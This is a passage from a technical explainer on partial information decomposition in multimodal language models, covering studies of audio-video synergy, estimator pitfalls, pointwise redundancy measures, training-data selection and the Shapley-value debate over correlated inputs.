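A question about a video with a soundtrack gives the model three inputs, and a full decomposition would have 18 atoms. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, avoid this by treating the question T as fixed context. They decompose only what the video V and the audio A add to it:

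I(Y;V,A|T) = U_video + U_audio + R + S

Sensory PID takes the model's answer as the target Y. It runs the model on the same question with both audio and video, then with noise in place of the audio, then with noise in place of the video. BATCH turns the results into PID atoms.

They applied it to three models that accept video, audio and text, using MUSIC-AVQA, a collection of questions about videos of musical performances. One set of 1,800 questions depends mainly on the sound and another mainly on the pictures. A third is meant to need both, with questions such as whether the violin is playing the higher pitch. The table gives the atoms in bits for the first and third sets.

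| Model and questions | Video-unique | Audio-unique | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B, sound | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.20 | 51.6% | 25.4% |
| VITA-1.5 7B, both | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8% | 56.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, sound | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.15 | 48.0% | 22.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, both | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, sound | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 55.2% | 42.1% |
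| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B, both | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0% | 58.0% |

Redundancy never exceeded 0.005 bits. Even on the questions meant to need both streams, synergy was only 10% to 13% of the total, and about 60% was unique to the video. Fang and colleagues call this a sensory synergy bottleneck.

### How solid is the bottleneck?

The atoms for the questions that need both streams add up to 2.17, 2.01 and 2.39 bits. The published prompt templates offer two or four options, and a choice among four contains at most 2 bits, so the totals are too high unless the models chose from a longer list.

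A longer list of possible answers would be hard to reconcile with the low redundancy. The published formula compares each prediction with the average answer over all questions, not just answers to the same question. If the possible answers included both "yes" and "violin", the question alone would rule out many of them. Both partial runs include the question, so BROJA would count that information as redundant, but the redundancy is only 0.005 bits.

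The low redundancy is also surprising because people can often both see and hear which instrument is playing. It could be an estimation error, since BATCH produces this pattern when its network doesn't reach the true minimum.

The bottleneck also depends on the redundancy measure. For VITA-1.5, the minimum rule would count all of the audio's 0.60 bits as redundant, which would lower video-unique information to 0.75 bits and raise synergy to 0.82 bits. Synergy would then be the largest atom, as it would for the other two models. The minimum rule has well-known faults, but using it would reverse the conclusion drawn from the same three mutual informations.

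The audio-unique figures are hard to reconcile with the accuracy figures. VITA-1.5 had about 0.6 bits of audio-unique information on both sets of questions. Removing the audio lowered its accuracy by 26.2 percentage points on the questions about sound but by only 1.6 points on the questions meant to need both streams.

One possible explanation is that accuracy depends only on the model's first choice, while information depends on all the probabilities. Suppose a model gives its chosen answer to a balanced yes-or-no question a probability of 99% with the audio and 60% without it. Removing the audio then reduces the information by about 0.89 bits without changing any answers. The audio may also have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers. Or the model may have guessed from the sound only when noise hid the video, in which case the audio-unique figure is weak evidence of how it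 normally decides.

Fang and colleagues also tested the models by shuffling the inputs, giving each question the video from another case while keeping its own audio, and then doing the reverse. The wrong video lowered accuracy much more than the wrong audio did, even on questions meant to need both. This is better evidence of reliance on vision than the atoms are, because it needs no redundancy measure and both streams are real recordings. It doesn't show that synergy is low, though, since the wrong video disrupts both synergy and the information unique to video.

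### The order of layers and the wording of the question

In all three models, video-unique information rose first, while audio-unique information and synergy rose mainly in the later layers. The early rise was steeper in VITA-1.5 than in the Qwen models. Fang and colleagues suggest that the models' intermediate decisions already lean towards the video before the models do much to combine it with the audio.

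In another test, they kept the video and audio the same but changed the question from whether the violin was playing the high pitch to which instrument was playing. Synergy in the late layers fell substantially, while the information from each stream in the early and middle layers changed little. This makes sense, because either the picture or the sound can be enough to identify an instrument. This is a single example, but it shows that synergy in a real model depends on the questions asked, as the question about the brown dog showed for a toy model.

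### Twenty more vision-language models

As a check on their method, Fang and colleagues also decomposed the answers of 20 vision-language models on six benchmarks. Their results broadly reproduce Xiu and colleagues' patterns. Synergy was larger than text-unique information on MMBench, POPE and MMStar, whose questions are designed to be unanswerable without the picture. Text-unique information made up over 60% of the total on PMC-VQA, Reefknot and MMMU, a set of college-level questions. Synergy had a rank correlation with the accuracy lost when the image was removed of about 0.8 or more on the first three benchmarks, and between 0.32 and 0.42 on the other three.

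This extends the earlier findings to two new benchmarks and a newer model family, Qwen3-VL. But both studies used BATCH, noise masking and many of the same models, so they could share the same errors. POPE has only yes-or-no questions, yet the published atoms add up to more than 1 bit for 16 of the 20 models, with the highest total, 1.38 bits, for Gemma3-12B.

### Sentiment, sarcasm and medical data

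Liang and colleagues applied BROJA to a much wider range of data in 2023. Their target was usually the correct label, so most of these results describe tasks rather than models. The table lists some of the results, measured in bits.

| Task | Inputs | R | Larger unique atom | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (MOSEI) | Video, text | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Sarcasm (MUStARD) | Video, text | 0.14 | 0.02 (video) | 0.34 |
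| Humour (UR-FUNNY) | Video, text | 0.06 | 0.04 (text) | 0.11 |
| Intensive care (MIMIC) | Fixed patient data, time series | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.01 |
| Survival with glioma | Tissue images, genes | 0 | 0.06 (genes) | 0.02 |
| Survival with pancreatic cancer | Tissue images, genes | 0 | 0.08 (genes) | 0.15 |
| Daily mood | Typed words, keystroke timing | 0.12 | 0.04 (timing) | 0.40 |

The sarcasm result fits the idea that sarcasm often comes from a mismatch between words and manner. In the intensive-care data, nearly all the information came from one of the two inputs, and models that used only one input did almost as well as those that used both.

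For sentiment, Liang and colleagues' main table gives 0.49 bits of unique information, which they attribute to language, but that figure is an average over three pairs of inputs, one of which doesn't include language. In their appendix, they assign the 0.70 bits in the table above to video. The labels for video and text are probably swapped there, because most of their models were about 80% accurate with the text and none was above 65% without it.

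For the two cancers, Liang and colleagues compared the atoms with the results of an earlier study's survival models, which were scored by how well they ranked patients by risk (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Adding images to genes raised the score from 0.792 to 0.808 for glioma, a brain tumour, and from 0.593 to 0.653 for pancreatic cancer. The gain was larger for pancreatic cancer, which also had more synergy.

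The samples were small, however. The 209 patients with pancreatic cancer were sorted into three groups by tissue image, three by genes and four by survival time. By the approximation used earlier, a table of that size would show 0.04 to 0.06 bits of synergy even if neither input was related to survival. Chance could therefore account for about a third of the reported 0.15 bits. For the 479 glioma patients, chance would produce about 0.02 bits, which is as much synergy as was reported.

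The mood data came from the phones of only 17 adolescents, who reported their mood each morning for up to six months. Words and typing habits can identify a person, and some people are generally happier than others. Some of the apparent information about mood may therefore be information about who was typing.

Liang and colleagues also tested sensor fusion, using a simulated robot arm that pushed a puck across a table. The largest atom was the camera's unique information about the puck's position, at 1.79 bits, and the other sensors added little that the camera lacked. Consistent with this, a model that combined the inputs in a more complex way did no better than models with a single input.

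Later clinical studies have dealt with some weaknesses of this kind of analysis. Choi and colleagues' correction accounts for incomplete patient records, and the 2026 glioma study that used InterSHAP examined the survival models' predictions as well as the data.

### When an input goes missing

Liang and colleagues decomposed the predictions of ten kinds of model and compared each input's unique information with the accuracy lost when that input was missing. The two had a correlation of 0.8.

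Losses were large when unique information was high, but not always small when it was low. Among cases with at most 0.05 bits of unique information, the loss had a correlation of 0.73 with synergy and 0.01 with redundancy. The equations predict this, since ablation measures unique information plus synergy.

Someone who wants to know how a model will cope with a broken microphone should therefore look at both atoms. Even their sum can mislead, though. In Fang and colleagues' audio results, the sum for VITA-1.5 was 0.82 bits on the questions meant to need both streams, but accuracy fell by only 1.6 points.

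The atoms can also help developers choose a model. For a new dataset, Liang and colleagues found the artificial dataset with the most similar atoms and picked the three models that had done best on it. Those models reached 95% to 100% of the best model's accuracy on six real datasets, though some of these results were easy to achieve. On the intensive-care data, for example, every model in the comparison was 91% or 92% accurate, so any choice would have reached at least 98% of the best model's accuracy.

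### Can people see the atoms?

The human ratings that Liang and colleagues used to check their estimates are only moderately reliable. In *Multimodal Fusion Interactions* (Liang, Cheng and colleagues, 2023), three annotators rated 50 cases from each of five datasets, scoring redundancy, synergy and each input's unique information from 0 to 5.

Overall agreement was between 0.43 and 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The paper that introduced CVX and BATCH reports 0.68 to 0.72 for what looks like the same procedure. Its main text gives 50 cases per dataset but its appendix gives 10, so the higher figures may come from a smaller sample.

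Agreement was much worse on whether the words alone were enough. On the three video datasets, agreement on language-unique information and synergy was between −0.14 and −0.03, slightly worse than chance.

They also disagreed about questions on pictures. For VQA 2.0, two annotators thought that synergy was the main contribution, while the third consistently chose the picture's unique information. All three had a reasonable case, because the picture contains the answer and the question determines which part of the picture to look at. (The published averages for VQA 2.0 show no unique information at all, which can't be right if one annotator consistently gave it a high rating.)

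Liang and colleagues therefore tried a less direct method. Annotators guessed the label from one input, and either they or other annotators gave a label after seeing both. The researchers treated the single-input guesses as the sources and the label given with both inputs as the target, then used BROJA to compute the atoms. Annotators agreed much better on these labels, at about 0.7 when they had both inputs.

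For questions about pictures, this method also found that synergy was by far the largest atom. For sarcasm, it found 0.36 bits of language-unique information and 0.32 bits of synergy, or 0.21 and 0.16 when the same person gave both labels. BATCH found almost no language-unique information in the same dataset. The comparison isn't exact, because BATCH used the clips and the correct labels, while the human method used people's guesses. But the human results don't confirm BATCH's finding that sarcasm is mostly synergy.

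### Neurons and prompt words as sources

The sources can be parts of the network instead of its inputs, and the atoms then describe how information is spread inside it. Proca, Rosas and colleagues (2022), in *Synergistic information supports modality integration and flexible learning in neural networks*, link synergy to how networks that solve several tasks combine modalities and learn flexibly.

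*A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations* (2022) uses partial information decomposition to measure how complex a network's internal representation is. This requires a redundancy measure that works for many sources, which rules out BROJA. The paper uses the shared-exclusions measure, which is based on the possibilities that both sources rule out. For two sources, the redundancy in a single case is:

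log₂ [p(y | X1=x1 or X2=x2) / p(y)]

It is what someone would learn about the outcome if told that at least one of the two observations is true, but not which one. R is its average over all cases.

If a post has neither a weapon nor a threat, knowing only that at least one of the two is absent is enough to be sure that the AND moderation system will clear it. This raises the probability of clearing from 0.75 to 1, a gain of 0.415 bits. If the post has a weapon but no threat, the statement is "there is a weapon or there is no threat". The system clears two of the three kinds of post that fit this statement, so the probability that it clears the post falls from 0.75 to 0.667, a change of −0.170 bits. A post with only a threat gives the same value, and a post with both features gives 0.415 bits.

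The average is 0.123 bits of redundancy, which leaves 0.189 bits of unique information for each source and 0.311 bits of synergy. BROJA gives 0.311 bits of redundancy, no unique information and 0.5 bits of synergy. "Synergy" therefore has different meanings in a study of neurons that uses shared exclusions and a study of inputs that uses BROJA, and their figures aren't directly comparable.

*DiffusionPID* (Zawar, Dewan and colleagues, 2024) applies the framework to text-to-image diffusion models, which make a picture by removing noise from it step by step. The sources are the words of the prompt, and the target is the generated picture, either as a whole or pixel by pixel. In a prompt such as "a baseball bat", one would expect synergy between the last two words, because "bat" alone could mean an animal and "baseball" alone could mean a ball. Zawar and colleagues conclude that the method helps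 diagnose what such models have learned.

### Steps of reasoning as sources

*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) uses the framework to find repetition in the written reasoning of language models. The two sources are the current step and all the earlier steps together, and the target is the final answer. The paper uses the BROJA measure and the CVX estimator.

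A single piece of reasoning is only one case, and the atoms are averages over many. To get more cases, Halder and colleagues had another model rewrite the problem and its solution up to 50 times with different numbers but the same steps. They then converted each step into an embedding and sorted the embeddings into ten groups. Their score for a step is:

R − η × max(U_current, S)

U_current is the information unique to the current step, and η is a constant (1.25 in their examples). A positive score marks the step as repetitive, because most of what it contributes was already available. They prove that if a step only repeats relevant material, with or without unrelated text, it has no unique or synergistic information and gets a positive score.

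They first tried the decomposition on artificial problems with the steps 3x, 2y and 3x + 2y. Most of the information in the first two steps was synergistic, because neither step alone is enough to work out the total. When they introduced errors into one of these steps, the synergy and that step's unique information fell, while the other step's unique information rose.

On PRMBench, a dataset of worked solutions with labels for redundant steps, the score identified those steps with 61.9% accuracy. Simpler methods based on step similarity and information gain reached 51.6% and 48.4%. The score is clearly better, but still too unreliable for judging individual steps.

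The small number of cases is a serious weakness. With ten groups for each source and for the answer, the 50 cases are spread across 1,000 cells. The cube-root rule mentioned earlier would allow only about four groups. Many pairs of groups will occur just once, which inflates synergy and can hide real repetition.

Halder and colleagues also counted the repetitive steps in each piece of reasoning and compared the count with its length. On a set of school mathematics problems, the rank correlation was 0.95 for a DeepSeek-R1 model, 0.91 for QwQ-32B and 0.73 for GPT-4.1. The count would rise with length even if every step had the same chance of being marked as repetitive, because longer reasoning usually has more steps. Comparing length with the share of steps marked as repetitive would be a fairer test.

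They then trained a smaller model on solutions with few or many repetitive steps. Training on solutions with fewer repetitive steps made the model's reasoning shorter and left its accuracy about the same. But these solutions also tend to be shorter, and a model trained on short solutions will probably write short ones. Training on solutions of equal length but different amounts of repetition would show whether the decomposition adds anything beyond a simple word count.

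## Can the split be made for a single decision?

When a moderation system flags a post, its author may want to know whether the picture or the text was responsible. The atoms don't show this directly, because they are averages over many cases.

### Information in one case

Pointwise mutual information is the change in surprisal that I_ccs uses, i(x;y) = log₂[p(y|x)/p(y)]. Its average over all cases is the ordinary mutual information.

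The AND system clears three quarters of posts. Suppose a post has a weapon but no threat, so the inputs are (1,0) and the answer is 0 (cleared). Seeing the weapon lowers the probability of clearing from 75% to 50%, so the image contributes log₂(0.5/0.75) = −0.585 bits. Seeing that there is no threat raises the probability from 75% to 100%, so the text contributes 0.415 bits. The two together also contribute 0.415 bits, because the text alone is enough to determine the answer.

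If a post has neither feature, either input alone provides the full 0.415 bits. If it has both, each input alone raises the probability of flagging from 25% to 50% (1 bit), and the two together raise it to 100% (2 bits). The image's average over the four kinds of post is (0.415 − 0.585 + 0.415 + 1)/4 = 0.311 bits, which does not show that the image is misleading for one of the four.

Pointwise information still depends on the population. If weapons still appear in half of all posts but threats appear in only 10%, independently of weapons, the system flags 5% of posts. For a flagged post, the image provides 1 bit and the text provides 3.32 bits, because threats are rarer and the presence of one raises the probability of flagging from 5% to 50%. The rule is the same as before, and the system needed both inputs equally. Shapley and interaction scores for this post wouldn't change if the baseline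 stayed the same.

### Three ways to split it

The three equations also hold for a single case, with pointwise values in place of the averages and small letters (r, u1, u2 and s) for the atoms. We again need a measure to determine r. For the post with only a weapon, r + u1 must equal −0.585, so at least one of the two is negative whichever measure we choose.

For I_ccs, Ince (2016), in *Measuring multivariate redundant information with pointwise common change in surprisal*, uses the local co-information c, which is the sum of the two inputs' separate values minus their joint value. Ince sets r to c if c and the three pointwise values all have the same sign, and to 0 otherwise. The 2017 version, in the collection *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from MultiSource Interactions*, explains why. If each input and the pair all make the outcome more likely, a positive c is redundant information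 and a negative c is synergistic information. If they all make it less likely, a negative c is redundant misinformation and a positive c is synergistic misinformation. Ince finds no clear interpretation for mixed signs, so doesn't count those cases as redundant.

Finn and Lizier's measure, from *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, avoids the problem of mixed signs by first writing pointwise information as the difference between two quantities that are never negative:

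i(x;y) = log₂[1/p(x)] − log₂[1/p(x|y)]

The first term is the specificity. It is large if the observation is rare, because a rare observation rules out many possibilities. The second is the ambiguity, which is large if the observation is rare among cases with this outcome. The redundancy is the smaller specificity minus the smaller ambiguity:

r = min{log₂[1/p(x1)], log₂[1/p(x2)]} − min{log₂[1/p(x1|y)], log₂[1/p(x2|y)]}

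For the post with only a weapon, both specificities are 1 bit, because half of all posts have a weapon and half have no threat. Among cleared posts, a third have a weapon and two thirds have no threat, so the ambiguities are 1.585 and 0.585 bits. The redundancy is 1 − 0.585 = 0.415 bits. The equations then give u1 = −1, u2 = 0 and s = 1.

Makkeh, Gutknecht and Wibral (2020) introduced the shared-exclusions measure in *Introducing a differentiable measure of pointwise shared information*. It sets r to the information in the statement that at least one of the two observations is true. They reason that anyone who knows either input can confirm this statement, so it contains only information that both inputs supply. Because the measure is differentiable, developers could use it as a training objective for a neural network. Researchers have also used it to study neurons.

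The table shows all three measures for single decisions. Each entry lists r, u1, u2 and s in bits, where input 1 is the image and input 2 is the text. In the last two rows, the values are the same for every post.

| Decision | I_ccs | Specificity and ambiguity | Shared exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND: neither feature, cleared | 0.415, 0, 0, 0 | 0.415, 0, 0, 0 | 0.415, 0, 0, 0 |
| AND: weapon only, cleared | 0, −0.585, 0.415, 0.585 | 0.415, −1, 0, 1 | −0.170, −0.415, 0.585, 0.415 |
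| AND: both features, flagged | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.415, 0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Exclusive-or | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | −0.585, 0.585, 0.585, 0.415 |
| Y = X1 (ignores the text) | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, −1, 1 | 0.415, 0.585, −0.415, 0.415 |

The measures agree about the post with neither feature, where either input alone was enough for the decision, but disagree about the other two AND posts. None of the measures gives quite what someone appealing a decision would expect.

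For the post with only a weapon, the text was enough by itself. I_ccs gives the text 0.415 bits of unique information but also gives 0.585 bits of synergy. This synergy only cancels the image's −0.585 bits, so it doesn't mean the system needed both inputs. Finn and Lizier's measure gives the text no unique information and counts its 0.415 bits as redundant with an image that favored the opposite decision.

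The system flagged the last kind of AND post only because both features were present, but I_ccs gives 1 bit of unique information for each input rather than the pure synergy one might expect. Each input doubled the probability of flagging, and doublings add on a logarithmic scale. The interaction score also depends on the scale of the output.

The bottom row is the most worrying for attribution. The system never uses the text, and the text is unrelated to the image, but only I_ccs gives the right result. The other two measures show redundancy between the text and the image, then assign the text negative unique information, which brings its total back to zero.

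Pointwise measures have a clear advantage when only one input is informative in each case and which one varies, as in the posts where either the picture or the caption identifies a cat or a dog. Finn and Lizier argue that no information can be redundant in such a case, and all three pointwise measures, unlike BROJA, credit the input that identified the animal.

### Should an atom be allowed to be negative?

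People who accept negative atoms interpret them as misinformation, though Finn and Lizier stress that the word implies no intent to mislead. The image helps on average but sometimes makes the actual answer look less likely. Makkeh and colleagues similarly describe negative shared information as information that would make a rational person more likely to predict the wrong outcome.

Both groups also prove that each of their atoms is an informative part minus a misinformative part, and that neither part is ever negative. For the post with only a weapon, the shared-exclusions redundancy of −0.170 bits is 0.415 bits of information minus 0.585 bits of misinformation. Allowing negative atoms lets both measures satisfy the target chain rule, so the redundancy about a two-part answer doesn't depend on which part the analyst considers first.

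The main objection to negative atoms is that atoms are supposed to be parts of a whole, and if some are negative, another can be larger than the whole. Averaged over all AND posts, Finn and Lizier's measure gives 0.561 bits of redundancy, −0.25 bits of unique information for each input, and 0.75 bits of synergy. The inputs therefore seem to share 0.561 bits, although neither provides more than 0.311 bits on its own.

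Misinformation is a natural interpretation of a negative pointwise value, because the weapon made clearing less likely. This interpretation is harder to apply to an atom that is still negative after averaging. Under shared exclusions, the redundancy of exclusive-or is −0.585 bits for every pair of inputs, so its average is also negative. For example, when both inputs are 1, the answer is 0, but someone who knew only that at least one input was 1 would think an answer of 1 twice as likely as 0.

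Makkeh and colleagues recognise that the average needs careful interpretation, because it applies to someone who receives only statements of this "at least one" kind and doesn't know that both halves are true. Anyone who did know that could work out both inputs and therefore the answer. A model that receives a picture and a caption is not limited to such statements, so it is hard to see what an auditor could learn about its decision from −0.585 bits of redundancy.

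### Local scores for vision-language models

The pointwise formulas need the probability of an answer given each input, which is hard to estimate for real pictures and questions. Fang and colleagues get around this by adapting BATCH. Separately from their work on sound and video, they calculate local scores for vision-language models and use them to choose which training examples to emphasise.

BATCH calculates each mutual information as an average over samples, so they keep the individual terms. The image's term for one sample is:

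Σ p(y|x1) log₂[p(y|x1)/p(y)]

The sum runs over all possible answers, not just the one the model gave, so the term can't be negative. For the AND post with only a weapon, it is ½ × (−0.585) + ½ × 1 = 0.208 bits. This shows that the image changed the prediction, but doesn't show that it favoured the wrong answer.

The four local scores then follow from the usual BATCH formulas. They also need a local value for I_Q, the information that the pair would provide under BATCH's learned distribution. An analyst can calculate this by fixing the image and averaging over texts, or by fixing the text and averaging over images. The choice matters even for AND with exact probabilities. For the post with only a weapon, the results in bits are:

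| Fixed input | Redundancy | Image-unique | Text-unique | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.415 | −0.208 | 0 | 0.208 |
| Text | 0.208 | 0 | 0.208 | 0 |

The second row is closer to what happened because the text determined the answer, but Fang and colleagues fix the image by default. They compared the two methods on 3,000 samples and found a rank correlation of 0.87 between the synergy scores. The choice of method therefore has a modest effect on the overall ranking but could change the explanation of an individual decision.

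The scores do better on the flagged post. Whichever input is fixed, they give 0.208 bits of redundancy and 1.79 bits of synergy, which fits a decision that depended on both inputs.

Fang and colleagues describe these as diagnostic contributions, not true pointwise atoms. A sample's score also depends on which other samples are in the same batch, so they average it over 50 random batches of 256. They then set negative scores to zero and express the rest as shares. For the post with only a weapon, this would give a synergy share of 33% with the image fixed, although the text alone was enough.

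### Using the scores to choose training data

To select training examples, Fang and colleagues combine the shares with a measure they call fusion potential. This is the amount by which the model's uncertainty falls when it goes from the more certain of its two single-input predictions to its prediction with both inputs. The score for an example is:

(1 − synergy share) × (1 − text-unique share) × fusion potential

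A high score is meant to identify examples where combining the picture and text could help but the model does little of it. Of 3,000 examples from MMBench, the 389 with the highest scores got triple weight. Another 746 with the highest text-unique shares got half weight, on the theory that these encourage the model to ignore the picture.

They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B with these weights and with several alternatives. The table shows accuracy on MMStar, whose questions are designed to require the picture, and MMMU, which relies more on knowledge.

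| Training | MMStar | MMMU |
|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 60.7% | 54.1% |
| Equal weights | 62.0% | 54.0% |
| Same weights, assigned at random | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| More weight on difficult examples | 62.5% | 54.3% |
| More weight where the picture reduces uncertainty most | 63.0% | 53.8% |
| Weights from the local scores | 64.3% | 53.5% |

The local scores raised MMStar accuracy by 2.3 percentage points over equal weights (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 3.2). The gain over the simpler rule based on the picture's effect was 1.3 points (0.2 to 2.4). Compared with equal weights, accuracy rose by 1.1 points on MMBench and 1.3 on POPE, but fell slightly on MMMU and on the medical questions in PMC-VQA.

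The method didn't work for every model. LLaVA-OneVision-7B gained 1.5 points on MMStar, but Gemma3-12B fell from 56.2% with equal weights to 54.3% with the local scores. On MMMU, Gemma fell from 59.3% to 54.1%. Fang and colleagues suggest that the weights strengthen an existing ability to combine inputs but can't create one in a model that relies heavily on language. Their explanation is plausible but based on only three models.

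The gains are good evidence that the whole selection rule is useful for Qwen, but weaker evidence for the local scores, because none of the comparisons used fusion potential alone. A ranking can also improve training on average even if many of the individual scores are wrong.

### Which input does a question need?

Another approach is to classify individual benchmark questions. LSMI (Lightweight Sample-wise Multimodal Interaction; Yang and colleagues, ICML 2025) estimates redundancy, synergy and the information unique to each modality for each sample. *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, October 2026) tested LSMI against human judgments and proposed its own method, SRCoD.

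SRCoD starts with LSMI's estimates, which use the correct answer as the target, and then adjusts them to fit the responses of 14 models. Each model answers every question four times, with both inputs, only the picture, only the question, and neither. The answer options are always visible. SRCoD fits these responses with item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question. From the fitted model, it calculates how likely a model of average ability is to answer correctly in each condition. It then gives the question four scores:

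- Redundant: the lower of the two single-input probabilities, minus the probability with neither input.
- Visual: the picture-only probability, minus the higher of the question-only probability and the probability with neither input.
- Textual: the same calculation with the picture and the question exchanged.
- Synergistic: the probability with both inputs, minus the higher of the two single-input probabilities.

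The highest score determines the category. These definitions closely match the everyday question of whether one input is enough, and they do not require a measure of redundant information at this stage.

Zhang and colleagues built the human labels from 1,000 questions in each of three benchmarks, choosing only questions that people could answer with both inputs. Five people answered each question with only the picture and answer options, and five with only the text. If most of a group were right, the input they saw counted as sufficient. A question was redundant if each input was sufficient on its own and synergistic if neither was. The table shows how often each method chose the same category as the human labels. Macro-F1 gives the four categories equal weight.

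| Method | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.250 | 0.239 |
| LSMI | 0.346 | 0.205 |
| Differences in model accuracy | 0.415 | 0.375 |
| M3IRT (item response theory without LSMI) | 0.558 | 0.542 |
| SRCoD | 0.613 | 0.600 |

LSMI was only somewhat more accurate than random choice, and its macro-F1 was lower. Simply comparing how often the models were right with and without each input worked better. SRCoD did best, but it still chose the wrong category for nearly four questions in ten. LSMI's estimates seem more useful as a starting point for SRCoD than for diagnosing a single question.

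Some of the disagreement may come from errors in the human labels rather than in the methods. If everyone guesses on a question with two options, a majority of the five annotators will be right half the time, and the input will count as sufficient. With four options, this happens about 10% of the time. Agreement between annotators was also moderate, at 0.56 for pictures and 0.63 for text.

### Decisions with a known cause

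Even perfect human labels wouldn't show what drove a model's decision. One question in the set asks which object has a green blanket on its back, with a bicycle, a car, a horse and a building as the options. People who saw only the text chose the horse because it was the only plausible answer, and people who saw only the picture chose it because horses dominate the scene. The text and picture are therefore redundant for this question, but a model that answers "horse" might have relied on the wording, on the most prominent object, or on finding the blanket.

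Zhang and colleagues also created pools of questions, half of which had pictures or text swapped in from other questions. SRCoD was good at selecting small sets of questions that ranked models in nearly the same order as the original benchmark. The researchers knew which questions they had altered, but not why a model gave any particular answer.

Fang and colleagues' work on sound and video comes closer to testing individual decisions. They compared Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's synergy on individual questions with the accuracy it lost when they shuffled the audio or video, and found that the two were related. Shuffling disrupts unique information as well as synergy, so this result can't confirm the split between them.

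A direct test would require a model that follows a known rule, such as a network trained to flag posts only when they contain both a weapon and a threat. Researchers could compare each post's scores with the rule. Neither Fang and colleagues nor Zhang and colleagues report such a test. According to Zhang and colleagues, studies of sample-level estimators such as LSMI have often relied on human judgments of plausibility when they used real data.

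## Do these quantities show what caused the decision?

Suppose a moderation system ignores the text of a post and flags the post if, and only if, the image shows a weapon. Half the posts it receives show a weapon, and the text contains a threat in exactly those posts. Let X1 indicate a weapon in the image, X2 a threat in the text, and Y a flag. Then Y = X1, and X2 always equals X1.

The inputs are duplicates, so every decomposition with non-negative atoms gives 1 bit of redundancy and no unique information, even though editing the text would not change any decision.

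If we shuffle the texts among the posts so that a threat no longer goes with a weapon, the whole bit becomes unique to the image. The model is the same in both cases, so the atoms describe a model together with a population of inputs. When information is redundant, someone could predict the answer from either input, but the model doesn't necessarily use both.

Three other systems would give the same answers to the original posts: one that reads only the text, one that needs both features (AND) and one that needs at least one (OR). The table gives their atoms in bits, using BROJA for the independent inputs. The last two columns show the effect of removing one feature from a post that has both.

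| System | Atoms, matching inputs | Atoms, independent inputs | Remove the weapon | Remove the threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the image | R = 1 | U1 = 1 | Answer changes | No change |
| Reads only the text | R = 1 | U2 = 1 | No change | Answer changes |
| AND | R = 1 | R = 0.311, S = 0.5 | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| OR | R = 1 | R = 0.311, S = 0.5 | No change | No change |

When the inputs always match, the four systems produce identical records, so no analysis of the recorded inputs and answers can tell them apart. When the inputs are independent, the atoms identify the two systems that read only one input, but they are still the same for AND and OR, since swapping 0 and 1 everywhere turns one into the other. Editing individual posts distinguishes all four systems.

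### Observed or independent inputs?

Researchers have argued over the same example when discussing Shapley values. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) considers a function that outputs X1, on data where X2 always equals X1. The average output is 0.5. For a post with a weapon the output is 1, so the Shapley values divide the difference of 0.5 between the two inputs. How they divide it depends on how the analyst fills in a missing input.

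The conditional, or observational, approach averages the output over the cases that match the known inputs:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The interventional approach sets the known inputs by hand and draws the others from their usual distribution, whatever the known values are:

v(S) = E[f(x_S, X_rest)]

Under the first formula, knowing that the text contains a threat also means knowing that the image shows a weapon, so the text gets a Shapley value of 0.25, the same as the image. Under the second formula, the text gets 0 and the image gets the full 0.5.

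Janzing and colleagues defend the second formula by distinguishing features in the world from the values that enter the program. Weapons and threats may have a common cause in the world, but anyone can give the program an input that contains a weapon and no threat. The formula's only causal assumption is that the program's inputs determine its output.

Their experiments add little to this argument. They used linear models and found smaller errors with the interventional formula, but they defined an input's true contribution as its coefficient times its distance from the average. For a linear model, this is exactly what the interventional formula gives. The experiments therefore test how well each method estimates a quantity defined by taking one side of the dispute.

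*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a debate over indirect influence, in which some researchers want to credit features that a model never reads. For example, a lending model might not receive an applicant's ethnicity but rely on a postcode that reveals it. A method that gives ethnicity a score of zero correctly shows that the model doesn't read it, but could hide the indirect influence that a discrimination audit is meant to find. Other researchers find it paradoxical to credit a feature that has no effect on the output.

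Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, sides with Janzing and colleagues. For two inputs, Rozenfeld shows that the conditional Shapley value is the average of two causal versions, one that assumes X1 influences X2 and one that assumes the reverse. The conditional approach therefore in effect treats a correlation as causation in both directions. In the moderation example, the first version gives all 0.5 to the image and the second gives all 0.5 to the text, so the average gives 0.25 to each input.

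*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which counts indirect effects but requires the analyst to know how the inputs influence each other. For example, the text gets some credit for the picture's effect if people write the text and then choose a picture to fit it, but none if software writes the text from the picture. The method is sensible for asking what would have happened if the author had written something else, but the analyst can't get the necessary causal knowledge from the model.

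The main objection to independent inputs is that they create cases the model never receives in normal use. Rozenfeld gives the example of a person under 16 with a driver's licence, and regards such cases as a practical problem that researchers can often reduce. The problem is more serious for models that answer questions about pictures, because shuffling can pair "What colour is the dog?" with a photograph without a dog. The model can only guess a colour or reply that there is no dog, and its response then affects the explanation of its answers to sensible questions.

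An analyst can't always avoid unusual cases, though. In the moderation example, only posts that never occur in the data would distinguish the four systems. How much this matters depends on the inputs. Someone may upload a post with a weapon and a harmless text tomorrow, so the system's response to it is worth knowing, but a question about a dog that isn't in the image is closer to a different task.

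### Decompositions that claim to measure causes

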